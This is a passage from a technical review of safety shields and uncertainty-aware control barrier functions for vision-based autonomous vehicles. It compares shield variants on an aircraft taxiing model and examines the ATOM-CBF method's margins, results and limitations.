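where γ is the lowest probability that an action which is acceptable in the true state keeps the vehicle safe for one step. In the taxiing model, γ is 1. With β = 0.95, the guarantee for 20 steps is only 36%. In 200 simulated runs, the plane avoided failure 66% of the time. To guarantee 99% over 20 steps, β would have to be at least 0.9995, and the shield might then block nearly everything.

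The next table compares several shields on the taxiing model over 20 steps. A run is stuck if the shield blocks every action.

| What the shield uses | β | Failed | Stuck | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest estimate only | 0.95 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Single belief, average frequencies | 0.95 | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Single belief, average frequencies | 0.90 | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| Range of beliefs, frequency intervals | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

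The interval shield reduces failures, but a single belief completes more runs. The size of the reduction is uncertain because Scarbro and Mangal chose each shield's β after comparing the results. At β = 0.95, the interval shield failed in 34% of runs, although a stricter threshold should not make it less safe. In a separate comparison using other perception data, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%, compared with 32% and 46% for the interval shield. Updating the range of beliefs also takes a lot of computation, and was practical for models with 16 and 50 states but not for those with 82 and 344.

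The intervals partly allow for errors that never appeared in the tests. The taxiing model has 16 states and 16 possible estimates, so for 95% overall confidence, each of the 256 intervals can have at most a 0.02% chance of being wrong. For a state with 400 test images, the interval for an error that never occurred runs from 0 to about 2.3%. Fog could push the true frequency above that limit, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

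Persistent errors are another problem, because the shield treats every estimate as fresh evidence. In the two-state example, suppose the plane stays on the right while a shadow makes the network output "left" for every image. If the two sides seem equally likely at first, the lowest possible probability of "left" rises to 94% after five images. The shield then allows an action that is safe only on the left.

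### Wider margins on unfamiliar inputs

Errors unlike those in their data can mislead all these methods except the estimate-only monitor. In *ATOM-CBF*, Yun and Azizan (2025) try to make the controller more cautious when the input itself looks unfamiliar. Their method needs a score u that is low for inputs like the training data and high for others, and they test two. Deep Ensemble trains five networks and measures how much their estimates differ. SCOD uses one network and compares its sensitivity to the new input with its sensitivity to the training data.

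On a calibration set, they find the largest ratio of actual error to score:

φ = max (error / u).

The margin for a new input is φ × u, where u is the input's SCOD score. Distance and angle each have their own φ, and the two resulting margins are combined. For a small racing car with a laser scanner, the average SCOD score on familiar data is 4.28 and φ for distance is 0.0369, so the distance margin is about 16 cm. On unfamiliar obstacles the score is about 2.5 times as high, so the margin grows to about 39 cm.

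The largest ratio is sensitive to a few calibration samples with an unusually low score and an ordinary error. Yun and Azizan therefore discard samples whose score is more than one standard deviation from the mean, which removes about 6,000 of 40,000. When they kept nearly all the samples, φ for distance more than doubled and the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 96.1% to 28.3%.

The controller uses a control barrier function, as in the earlier method with a conformal bound, but here the error margin changes with each input. The perception network was trained only on round obstacles up to 0.5 m in radius, while the test obstacles were squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m.

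| Controller | Reached the goal | Deadlocked | Collided | Distance error within margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | – |
| SCOD margin | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| Deep Ensemble margin | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

Each row covers 1,000 simulated runs. With no collisions in 1,000 runs, the true rate for such obstacles is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. But the SCOD margin covered the actual distance error in only about a fifth of time steps. The margin clearly made the car behave more safely, but it cannot have done so by being a valid error bound. Some errors may have been harmless, for instance because they made the obstacle seem closer than it was.

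A second test used camera images from a simulated four-legged robot. In washed-out light, with a cube in place of the familiar sphere, the robot collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in no runs with either margin. The robot had no destination, so the test does not show whether it could still do anything useful with a margin.

An existing theorem guarantees safety if the margin is always at least as large as the error. Yun and Azizan do not claim that this holds for unfamiliar inputs, and they describe their assurances as empirical. When no available action satisfies the safety condition, their controller may break it at a high penalty. The method depends on the score rising whenever the network is badly wrong. But five networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake, and the controller then applies a narrow margin to a wrong estimate.
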